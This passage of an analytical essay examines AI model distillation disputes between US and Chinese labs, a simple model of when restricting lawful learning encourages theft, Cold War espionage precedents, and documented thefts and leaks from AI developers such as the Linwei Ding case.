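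China's commerce ministry rejected the September advisory as groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique through which models learn from one another. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies have disclosed in their research reports that they distil Chinese models. A fuller version of the statement, in the state-run Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, calls the geographic restrictions in the labs' user agreements overly broad and unfair.

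The double standard is partly real. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But learning from a Chinese open-weight model is different from using Claude under a false name. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and restricts the use of Claude's output to train competing models. OpenAI has a similar restriction, with exceptions.

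A Reuters report in The Straits Times says that distillation is not illegal. This is a news agency's summary, not a court ruling, and it covers the technique rather than everything a firm might do to get the data. Breach of terms fits the published evidence better than theft does. In February, Anthropic accused the three labs of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the September advisory also refers to terms of use. Using fraudulent accounts could raise further legal problems, but that is separate from training on the answers.

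The US and Chinese governments may be closer on distillation than their statements suggest. When US officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing concrete. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

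### What blocking has achieved

A lab can make a model harder to distil without taking it off the market. The September advisory recommends stricter checks on who is behind an account and closer monitoring of unusually heavy use. Help Net Security lists other measures for suspected campaigns, such as limiting how much reasoning the model shows, varying its answers or quietly passing the requests to a weaker model. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Zhou, Anthropic has since stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract.

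These defences can harm honest customers. A software company that runs agents day and night can look much like a distiller. If the lab wrongly flags the company, it gets worse answers without knowing why.

There are signs that the defences work. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The claim rests on that single anonymous source, and new American limits on overseas computing power threatened to delay the model further. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, on 23 November.

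If some labs block distillation, followers may switch to others. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A follower needs only one good model to distill from, so the labs with the strictest controls gain little if a competitor with a comparable model is less careful.

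### A model that nobody outside can query

One argument holds that a lab whose models speed up its own research won't pull steadily away from its rivals, as some people expect, because labs sell their models. Suppose a lab uses one model to build a better one, uses that to build a third, and then sells the third. A rival can use the third model to build a fourth without having paid for the research behind the earlier ones. A rival can therefore buy more of the lab's progress when the lab puts more of it into products.

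A follower can benefit from a purchased model even without training on its output. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse code for its own software development. An automated researcher sold to the public would offer far more help of this kind. A lab might forbid rivals to use it for AI research, but would then have to enforce the ban against customers who hide their identities.

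The argument shows that followers can save a lot of money, but not that they would take the lead. The lab that built the third model owns it, probably has more chips to run it on, and can start on the fourth before anyone else has access to the third.

The lab can also keep the third model to itself. It could sell a weaker general model, a strong but narrow one, or finished products that the internal system helped make. If AI research takes a lot of computing power, the lab could instead limit how much any outside customer may use. Epoch AI lists this kind of withholding among the main limits on distillation.

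Rivals may still gain some of an internal model's ability by distilling a weaker public version. Engadget explains that Anthropic offered Mythos, its strongest cybersecurity model, only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing, and created Fable to bring some of its capabilities to the public. If the three agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot then distilled Fable. But Moonshot could learn only from the outputs available to Fable's customers, and K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in the government tests on Chrome. That fits the idea that a lab can keep a dangerous skill from rivals by withholding the model, but Moonshot's training choices could explain the result just as well.

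An automated researcher that stayed inside the lab would be even harder to copy by distillation. Its most useful skills would show over weeks of work, as it chose experiments, read the results and decided what to try next. The record of that work, including all the reasoning that labs hide from customers, would be ideal training material for a rival. But the record would be in the lab's own logs, so a rival would have to steal it.

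## Does closing lawful channels make theft more likely?

A rival that loses a lawful way to learn will steal only if it expects to gain more than it risks losing, and closing lawful channels can make theft either more or less worthwhile.

### The case for substitution

A small model shows why theft might replace lawful learning. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study. Suppose that catching up with the leading lab is worth *G* to a rival, and that lawful channels deliver a share *L* of that value. The rest, (1 − *L*)*G*, is what the rival could still gain by stealing. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *C*, which includes the penalties the thief expects to pay. On average, an attempt adds

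*p*(1 − *L*)*G* − *C*

to what the rival already gets lawfully.

Suppose the model is worth *G* = 100 to a rival, and an attempt to steal it costs *C* = 10 and succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3. If the share of that value available through lawful channels, *L*, is 80%, theft can add only 20. The expected gain is 6, so the attempt loses 4 on average. If *L* falls to 40%, theft can add 60. The expected gain rises to 18, and the attempt comes out 8 ahead on average. The rival breaks even when *L* is two-thirds.

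The model holds *p* and *C* fixed, but a lab that stops publishing may also guard its files better. With *L* at 0.4, theft is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls below one-sixth. The lab would therefore have to cut the thief's chance of success nearly in half to offset the added incentive to steal.

Closing lawful channels may also make theft less likely to succeed, even if the lab does nothing else to prevent it, because secrets are often stolen through those same channels. A researcher who moves to a rival may take both general skill and a copied file, so a lab that stops its people from leaving for rivals also loses fewer files.

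Theft also has to be worth more than the alternatives. At *L* = 0.4, the rival spends 10 on an attempt that is worth 18 on average. If spending the same 10 on research would return 20, it should do the research, even though theft would be profitable.

### What a thief can use

The model so far assumes that a successful thief can use everything it takes. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gives the classic reason to doubt this. It argues that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside knowledge, depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one study it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than those who didn't, partly because they understood the concepts behind the commands.

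A rival that can't read the leader's papers or hire its staff may therefore get less out of a stolen training recipe. The Soviet Union had this problem in much of its industry during the Cold War. *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (The Diplomat, 2017) says that the technology the Soviets stole often led to technical dead ends instead of sustained progress.

The simplest way to add this to the model is to assume that the part a thief can use equals *L*. The expected gain is then proportional to *L*(1 − *L*), which is largest when *L* is one-half, because a rival has little left to steal when the channels are wide open and can't make sense of what it steals when they are completely shut. With the numbers above, the expected gain never exceeds 7.5, which is less than the cost of 10. If the cost were 5, the expected gain would exceed it only while *L* was between about 0.21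 and 0.79.

That assumption is too strong. Cohen and Levinthal attribute absorptive capacity mainly to a firm's own research and experience, which it keeps when other firms stop publishing. The leading Chinese developers train large models and run many experiments of their own. Suppose instead that a rival could use half of what it stole even with every lawful channel shut, and that this share rises steadily to all of it as the channels open. The table shows the net gain from an attempt under each assumption, with *G*, *p* and *C* as before.

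| Share delivered lawfully (*L*) | Thief can use everything | Thief can use at least half | Usable part equals *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −4 | −4.6 | −5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2.6 | −2.8 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 4.4 | −5.2 |
| 0 | 20 | 5 | −10 |

If a rival could use at least half of what it stole without lawful help, each further closure of a lawful channel makes theft more attractive. If it could use less than half, closing channels eventually starts to protect the lab. The absorptive-capacity argument for closure is therefore strongest for newcomers and weakest for rivals only a few months behind.

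The motive to steal could be strongest in the first few years after lawful channels close. Cohen and Levinthal describe learning as cumulative, so a firm that stops investing in a field early may be unable to return to it later. It follows that a rival keeps what it learned while the channels were open. When they close, the rival starts to fall behind on new knowledge at once, but its existing skills go out of date slowly.

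Absorptive capacity also matters less for stolen weights than for stolen recipes.

### East Germany under embargo

The best measurement of what a cut-off rival gains by spying comes from the Cold War. Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc from the late 1940s, at first mainly weapons and later a growing list of advanced industrial goods. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), used a large network of informants in the West to get the technology anyway. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the service's records to estimate the effect on the East German economy. An earlier draft (2017) describes the data and method at length.

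A Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989. An evaluator recorded each item's date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of them concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. The median informant sent four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

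The economists then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether sectors that received more stolen information relative to their output over three years narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, changes that affected all sectors in a given period, patent applications in both countries and the initial gap.

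Stolen information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. In the 2017 draft, an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information (about 1.4 more items per million euros of output) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. The published paper estimates that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Spying therefore raised it by about 15%, as the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) explains. The draft implies an increase of only about 6%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

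Rapid invention in a West German industry could have widened its productivity lead over East Germany while also giving spies more to steal, which would make spying look less useful than it was. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's information. They found essentially no relation between the amount East Germany stole and those countries' productivity gaps with West Germany. They also used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs, as a source of variation in spying that the Stasi did not choose. The resulting estimate of spying's effect was more than twice as large as the main one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

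Most of what the Stasi collected was probably dispensable. Its evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they graded as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items with low ratings also seemed to raise productivity, while those rated average or "valuable" did not, so the grades are a rough guide to usefulness.

Each stolen item did about 12 times as much to narrow the gap in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to West Germany's level as in the quarter where it was furthest behind. In the latter quarter, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the stronger sectors were better able to use stolen knowledge, an ability known as absorptive capacity. If the same holds in AI, the greatest threat to a lab is theft by the rival just behind it.

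The evidence that spying replaced lawful trade is weaker. If it did, a stolen item should have been worth more in sectors where East Germany had the most trouble importing. The researchers found no sign of this. They suggest that two effects cancelled out, because sectors that imported less needed the information more but also lacked the foreign equipment that would have made it useful. But the test measured only the value of each item, not how many items the Stasi chose to steal, and it had no fully open sector for comparison because the whole country was under embargo.

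East German spying increased as the embargo tightened. The Stasi received 6,740 items in 1979 and 15,658 in 1988, and the West stepped up its efforts to restrict technology after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. But the increase began in 1980, and East Germany's leaders had already decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, so they would have wanted more Western electronics whatever Reagan did. West Germany, which faced no embargo, appears to have done very little industrial spying in the East. That fits the argument that closing lawful channels encourages theft, but West Germany also had much less to learn from East Germany.

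In November 1986, for example, the director of the state-owned optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Sources delivered logic technology, manufacturing information and a chip during 1988. The Stasi had a branch office at the company. The company's engineers knew enough to list what they needed, which itself took considerable skill.

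Spying came at the expense of East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. By the draft's estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information cut patent applications by about half their average level, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on productivity. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued that the programme ultimately failed because the secrecy of espionage conflicted with the openness science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying displaced research but consider the programme a success overall. In their simulation of an East Germany without spies, extra domestic research makes up for only about a quarter of the lost productivity.

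Even successful spying did not let East Germany catch up with West Germany. In electronics, the sector East German spies targeted most, West Germany's productivity lead grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. In the 2017 simulation, the lead without espionage is 562%. That figure is probably too high, because the simulation gives each piece of stolen information the same effect in every sector. Stolen information seems to have helped least in the sectors furthest behind, and electronics was one of them.

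BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that the researchers still consider their findings relevant today, especially to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia, though they acknowledge that a planned economy under embargo differs from today's market economies and that spying technology has changed. An AI lab would resemble Carl Zeiss Jena more than the average East German factory, since its specialists would know what they wanted.

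### The missing fission papers

The Soviet atomic bomb is a famous case of a rival noticing that publication had stopped. In 1940 the physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without anything hitting it. In 1942, when Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he concluded Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and that he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

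Flyorov drew the right conclusion from the journals, but Soviet intelligence already knew about the British and American work. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet sources revealed that these efforts were large shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Flyorov's letter may have added to the pressure on Stalin, but it did not prompt the espionage.

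The letter also wasn't enough by itself to start a programme. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, part of a digital archive of Soviet documents, says that Stalin started a small one in late 1942 or early 1943 after prodding from his scientists and reports from his spies. Scientific Russia adds that the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The scientists' prodding and the spies' reports both favoured a programme and came at about the same time, so it isn't possible to tell how much the missing papers contributed.

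Open papers had already given Soviet scientists the idea of a bomb. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov wrote a secret letter to the defence commissar urging military use of atomic energy, relying on recent research published mostly abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The papers did not persuade the government to act, because the prevailing assumption was that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The spies' reports undermined that assumption by showing that the British and Americans thought a bomb was worth an enormous effort.

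Spies later supplied designs as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. The Soviet Union tested that bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Any figure for the time the spies saved is a judgement, because nobody can observe how long the project would have taken without them.

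The Soviet physicists could use these secrets because their field had been open for so long. Högselius and Klüppelberg write that the Kremlin turned to scientific expertise built up over the previous two decades. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the project, had already reviewed the conditions for a uranium chain reaction at a conference in 1940. Western physicists had been reluctant to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret. By the time the papers stopped, the Soviet scientists had learned enough to understand what the spies brought them.

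The Soviet atomic project had intelligence reports, but these could not provide uranium or factories. In September 1944 its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading for more support from Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief responsible for the project. Similarly, a stolen recipe for training an AI model doesn't provide the chips needed to run the training.

The case is some evidence that closing lawful channels is most dangerous while a rival's skills are fresh. It does little to show that closure causes theft, because the Soviet Union would probably have spied on its allies' weapons research whether or not they published the physics behind it.

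Flyorov's discovery suggests a separate risk for AI labs. A lab that stops publishing on one promising line of research may draw attention to it. But the silence would be harder to interpret than it was in 1942, because AI labs also withhold papers for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Firms and states as thieves

A rival company weighs theft differently from a state such as East Germany or the Soviet Union, because it can be sued and its employees can go to prison. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign entity faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. A company also usually has hiring as a lawful alternative, so its *L* starts higher. American chemical companies caught up with the leaders in the 19th century by recruiting German chemists, who brought trade secrets with them.

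A state can deny involvement and refuse to hand over its agents. It may still face sanctions or lose some of its spies, but these penalties rarely come close to those a convicted company would face. Money is hardly an obstacle either. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. The American Economic Association puts the economic return on the spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Glitz and Meyersson advise caution about the budget figure because it may leave out large costs, but even a budget 100 times as big would have been small compared with that return.

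These differences matter more in the model than a moderate change in *L*. With *G* still at 100 and *p* at 0.3, suppose that prosecution raises a company's cost to 25. Theft is then worthwhile for the company only if lawful channels deliver less than about 17% of the value of catching up. For a state whose cost is 2, theft is worthwhile until they deliver about 93%. Narrowing the channels from 80% to 40% therefore changes neither decision, because the state steals at both levels and the company at neither. But it triples what the state would gain from a successful theft, which could persuade it to put more people and money into the effort. A state probably also has a better chance of success, which further separates its incentives from the company's.

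*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly known attempts to steal proprietary information from American companies and attributes 79% of them to China. Only 27 cases involved a publicly traded suspect company, and in most cases Kao and Tadepalli could not identify a suspect firm. Many of the people involved meant to start their own business or pass the information to a small one. Other cases led to universities or to agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security.

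The choice of targets suggests that strategic interests matter, though companies also have good commercial reasons to steal from industry leaders. In more than half of the cases, the target was among the three largest listed companies in its narrow industry. Of the industries that thieves targeted, 88% made goods with both military and civilian uses, compared with 47% of industries in general.

The figures are biased because they include only attempts that someone detected and made public. The thieves succeeded in 77% of these, but that rate can't be used as *p*, since nobody knows how many successes and failures are missing. The share attributed to China also depends partly on which countries prosecutors focused on. Congress passed the 1996 law largely out of concern about France, which wanted a computer industry to rival America's, and American investigators focused on China later.

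Hiring and theft often went together. David Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, accepted a job as a vice-president in the Shanghai office of the Japanese firm Nippon Paint. He downloaded Valspar's trade secrets to a thumb drive, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. Kao and Tadepalli say that many cases follow the same pattern, with an employee copying files in return for money and a job in China. A lab that makes it harder for staff to join rivals would prevent some of these thefts, but also some lawful learning. The argument that closing lawful channels encourages theft is stronger for hacking, which doesn't need anyone to change jobs.

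After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research and development spending both fell by about 40% within five years, relative to other firms in its industry. Companies that thieves targeted unsuccessfully showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the theft caused the damage. The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that stolen technology goes out of date sooner in fast-moving fields, although they accept that there are others. If they are right, an ordinary technical secret from an AI lab would lose its value quickly.

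A victim's loss is also a poor measure of the thief's gain. American exports in the targeted industries fell by about 40% over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China won a larger share of the international market as a result. Chinese exports rose even in industries where the attempted theft failed. The thieves may have gained in their home market, which the trade figures don't cover, or they may have struggled to use what they took.

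Companies that lost secrets did not become noticeably more closed. They kept patenting with foreign inventors and did not cut their hiring of Chinese graduates with advanced science and engineering degrees. This is some evidence against a cycle in which theft leads to secrecy and secrecy to more theft, at least in ordinary industry. AI labs may react differently, since American officials are pressing them to restrict access.

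A state can also steal on a company's behalf, as the Stasi did for Carl Zeiss Jena. The company gets the secrets while the state's spies take the risks. The company also has the specialists that an intelligence agency lacks, so together they can steal with little difficulty and have a good chance of using what they take. Lawful learning adds to the danger, because a company that has spent years reading papers and hiring well knows exactly what to ask the spies for.

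## What has been stolen from AI developers so far?

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files while he was arranging a second career in China. The theft involved no hackers, and prosecutors have not proved that it involved spies. Evidence for other cases comes from press reports, unproven lawsuits or files that turned up online. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a rival company or a state holds stolen weights of a leading model, but a competent state would try hard to keep such a theft secret.

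### Linwei Ding's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential material about Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors set out their allegations about how he used that access in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), and a jury later convicted him on every count.

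Ding began moving files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

Accounts of the case give several other totals. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding stole more than 2,000 pages, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* refers to more than 500 files. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, the trade secrets were supposedly in only 105 documents. Ding's lawyers argued that even those did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

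The stolen secrets concerned Google's systems for training and running large models, including the design of its own AI chips and the software that assigns work to them. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking any model's weights. A thief with these documents would still have needed to build or buy the hardware, write much of the software and train a model.

### A job offer and a start-up

Ding himself benefited most from his theft. In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China from late October and met investors for Rongshu.

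By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models on many chips at once. According to Bloomberg Government, he claimed to investors that he was one of only ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. A Zhisuan document he circulated that November mentioned the company's experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

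He told Google about neither company. The pattern is a common one in Kao and Tadepalli's collection of thefts from American companies.

### How Google found out

Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, this time from China to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

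Google then learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network history and found uploads going back 19 months. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Google had the evidence in its logs for most of that time, but apparently had no reason to look until Ding uploaded more files and pitched his company to investors. If he had done neither, he might have left with the documents without Google ever knowing. Ding falls in RAND's OC3 grade because he was an insider, although his method took little money or skill.

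### From 14 convictions to seven

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. The Justice Department called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts in August, less than seven months after that conviction, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding, while taking the files between May 2022 and April 2023, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

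The dates in the indictment help explain why. Its evidence about the Chinese government includes a slide presentation citing Chinese AI policy, an application to a state-sponsored talent programme and a memo about selling to public bodies, all from November and December 2023, more than six months after the period that Chhabria considered. They suggest that Ding wanted the state's money and business once he had a company, which is different from stealing on its orders.

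Judge Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. He called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. When he sentenced Ding on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", Mint reports. Perhaps Ding copied the files methodically but had only a poor plan for using them.

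Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison for Linwei Ding, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). He got one day less than 12 months, which was still longer than the standard range of zero to six months, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that he must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

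The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The payments total about 14 months of the salary that Rongshu had offered. The expected penalty for an individual thief can therefore be far lower than the 15-year statutory maximum for espionage suggests, especially if a thief who avoids Ding's mistakes is unlikely to be caught. Besides the fine and the prison term, Ding lost his career at Google.

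Companies that benefit from stolen secrets also risk sanctions. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that on 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions may freeze their American assets and restrict their banking, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, though prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed 7% of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. China's commerce ministry said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

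If these sanctions hold, a Chinese investor with business in America will have more reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, but the sanctions would do little to deter a state agency with no American assets to freeze.

### The breach at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

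In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The OpenAI breach is an example of the leaks through conversation that RAND's experts worried about, though nobody outside the company can judge how useful the stolen conversations were. The public knows only who OpenAI believes took them, and it learned of the theft from a newspaper more than a year later.

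### Lawsuits between AI companies

Companies have more reason to publicise a theft when they can sue a competitor over it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI brought the most prominent cases of 2025. In August it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired several xAI employees to get xAI's source code and other secrets. OpenAI denied the claims.

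A federal judge dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised version. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged its recruits to steal, or that the recruits used stolen secrets once they worked there. She did not decide whether any of the recruits had copied files.

In such cases, copying will probably remain easier to prove than use. The former employer can search its own logs for downloads, as Google did with Ding, but it can't inspect the new employer's training code. Two labs may also develop the same method independently, so a similar product is weak evidence of theft. A company could therefore benefit from stolen research without leaving the evidence a court needs.

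### Have weights been stolen?

As of December 2025, there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was guided by more than 100 independent experts. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026, Alper writes that few cases are known. The difference depends on whether some leaks of less advanced or less closely guarded models count as thefts.

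The case closest to a theft by hackers involved NovelAI, a small company that sells tools for generating stories and pictures. In October 2022, it announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. Files that then circulated online included the weights of its image model.

Other weights were leaked by people who already had them. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that it was an old model.

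The table sorts the cases by what left the company, how it left and who stood to gain.

| Case | What was taken | Route | Beneficiary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and data-centre software | Insider | Ding and his start-up | Trade-secret convictions; both sides appealing |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of research from staff discussions | Intrusion | Unknown | Press report |
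| xAI and Li, 2025 | Documents about Grok | Insider | Li and, xAI alleged, OpenAI | Allegation |
| xAI and OpenAI, 2025 | Source code and other secrets | Insiders who changed jobs | OpenAI, according to xAI | Allegation; original complaint dismissed |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Code and weights | Intrusion | Anyone who downloaded them | Company confirmed the breach |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights | Leak by someone with access | Anyone who downloaded them | Weights posted online |
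| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an old model | Customer's employee | Anyone who downloaded them | Company confirmed the leak |

In each of these cases where weights got out, someone published them. Publication helped rivals a little, but it also revealed the leak to the owner. None of the cases involves a thief known to work for a state or the newest model of a leading lab.

Distillation campaigns don't belong in the table because the follower collects a model's answers, not its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That conclusion doesn't imply that any Chinese developer has an American lab's weights.

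### Khanna's questions to five companies

Labs presumably know more about attempted thefts than they have published. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get unlawful access to their weights, and asked what security they had in place to prevent it.

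Khanna warned that China could erase America's lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model. He also warned that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The letters contained no new evidence that either kind of theft had happened. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

Answers to Khanna's first question would be valuable even if every attempt had failed, because nobody outside the labs can tell whether the absence of confirmed thefts is due to good security or a lack of serious attackers without knowing how many attempts there have been. A lab has reasons not to answer, since a list of attempts might alarm its customers and reveal which ones it can detect. Khanna is in the minority party on his committee, so he can't compel the companies to reply.

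### Why a state's theft might never show

A criminal who steals weights usually has to reveal the theft to profit from it, by demanding a ransom or offering the file for sale. An activist may want to publish the weights. A state that wants the model for its own use does not need to reveal the theft. It can run the copy in its own data centres and describe any results as its own work. Publishing the weights would share the advantage with every other country and prompt the victim to improve its security.

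The public would then learn of the theft only if the victim or an intelligence agency detected it and someone chose to disclose it. Detection can take a long time. Google went 19 months without detecting Ding's theft, and Ding was an amateur compared with a state agency. The breach at OpenAI shows how a victim can detect a breach without disclosing it to the public. A government that discovered a theft by spying on the thief might also stay silent to protect its source. The House committee's report has a classified annex, so its published findings may not include everything its investigators saw.

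A lack of public reports can be weak evidence that no theft has occurred, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model. If victims or agencies detect half of such thefts and disclose 40% of those they detect, the public learns of 20% of thefts. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only from 30% to about 26%. If the public would learn of 90% of thefts, hearing nothing should lower it to about 4%.

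The record is therefore decent evidence that criminals and activists have not stolen a leading lab's newest weights. It is much weaker evidence that states have not. Researchers can measure East Germany's spying today largely because its records survived after the state collapsed.

The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence that they, at least, did not have the leading models. If the American government's account of distillation is correct, Moonshot went to great trouble to collect answers from Claude Fable 5. A company that had Fable's weights could have generated as many answers as it liked on its own chips, without using fake accounts or risking being cut off. But an intelligence service might hold a model without sharing it with companies, because their products could reveal the theft. This evidence also applies only to the models that those developers were distilling.

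### Whether closed channels came first

None of these cases clearly began because a rival had lost a lawful way to learn. Ding started uploading files in May 2022, almost three years before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's embargo on papers. The American government did not impose its broad restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022. Hiring was also still possible, since Rongshu was offering him a job.

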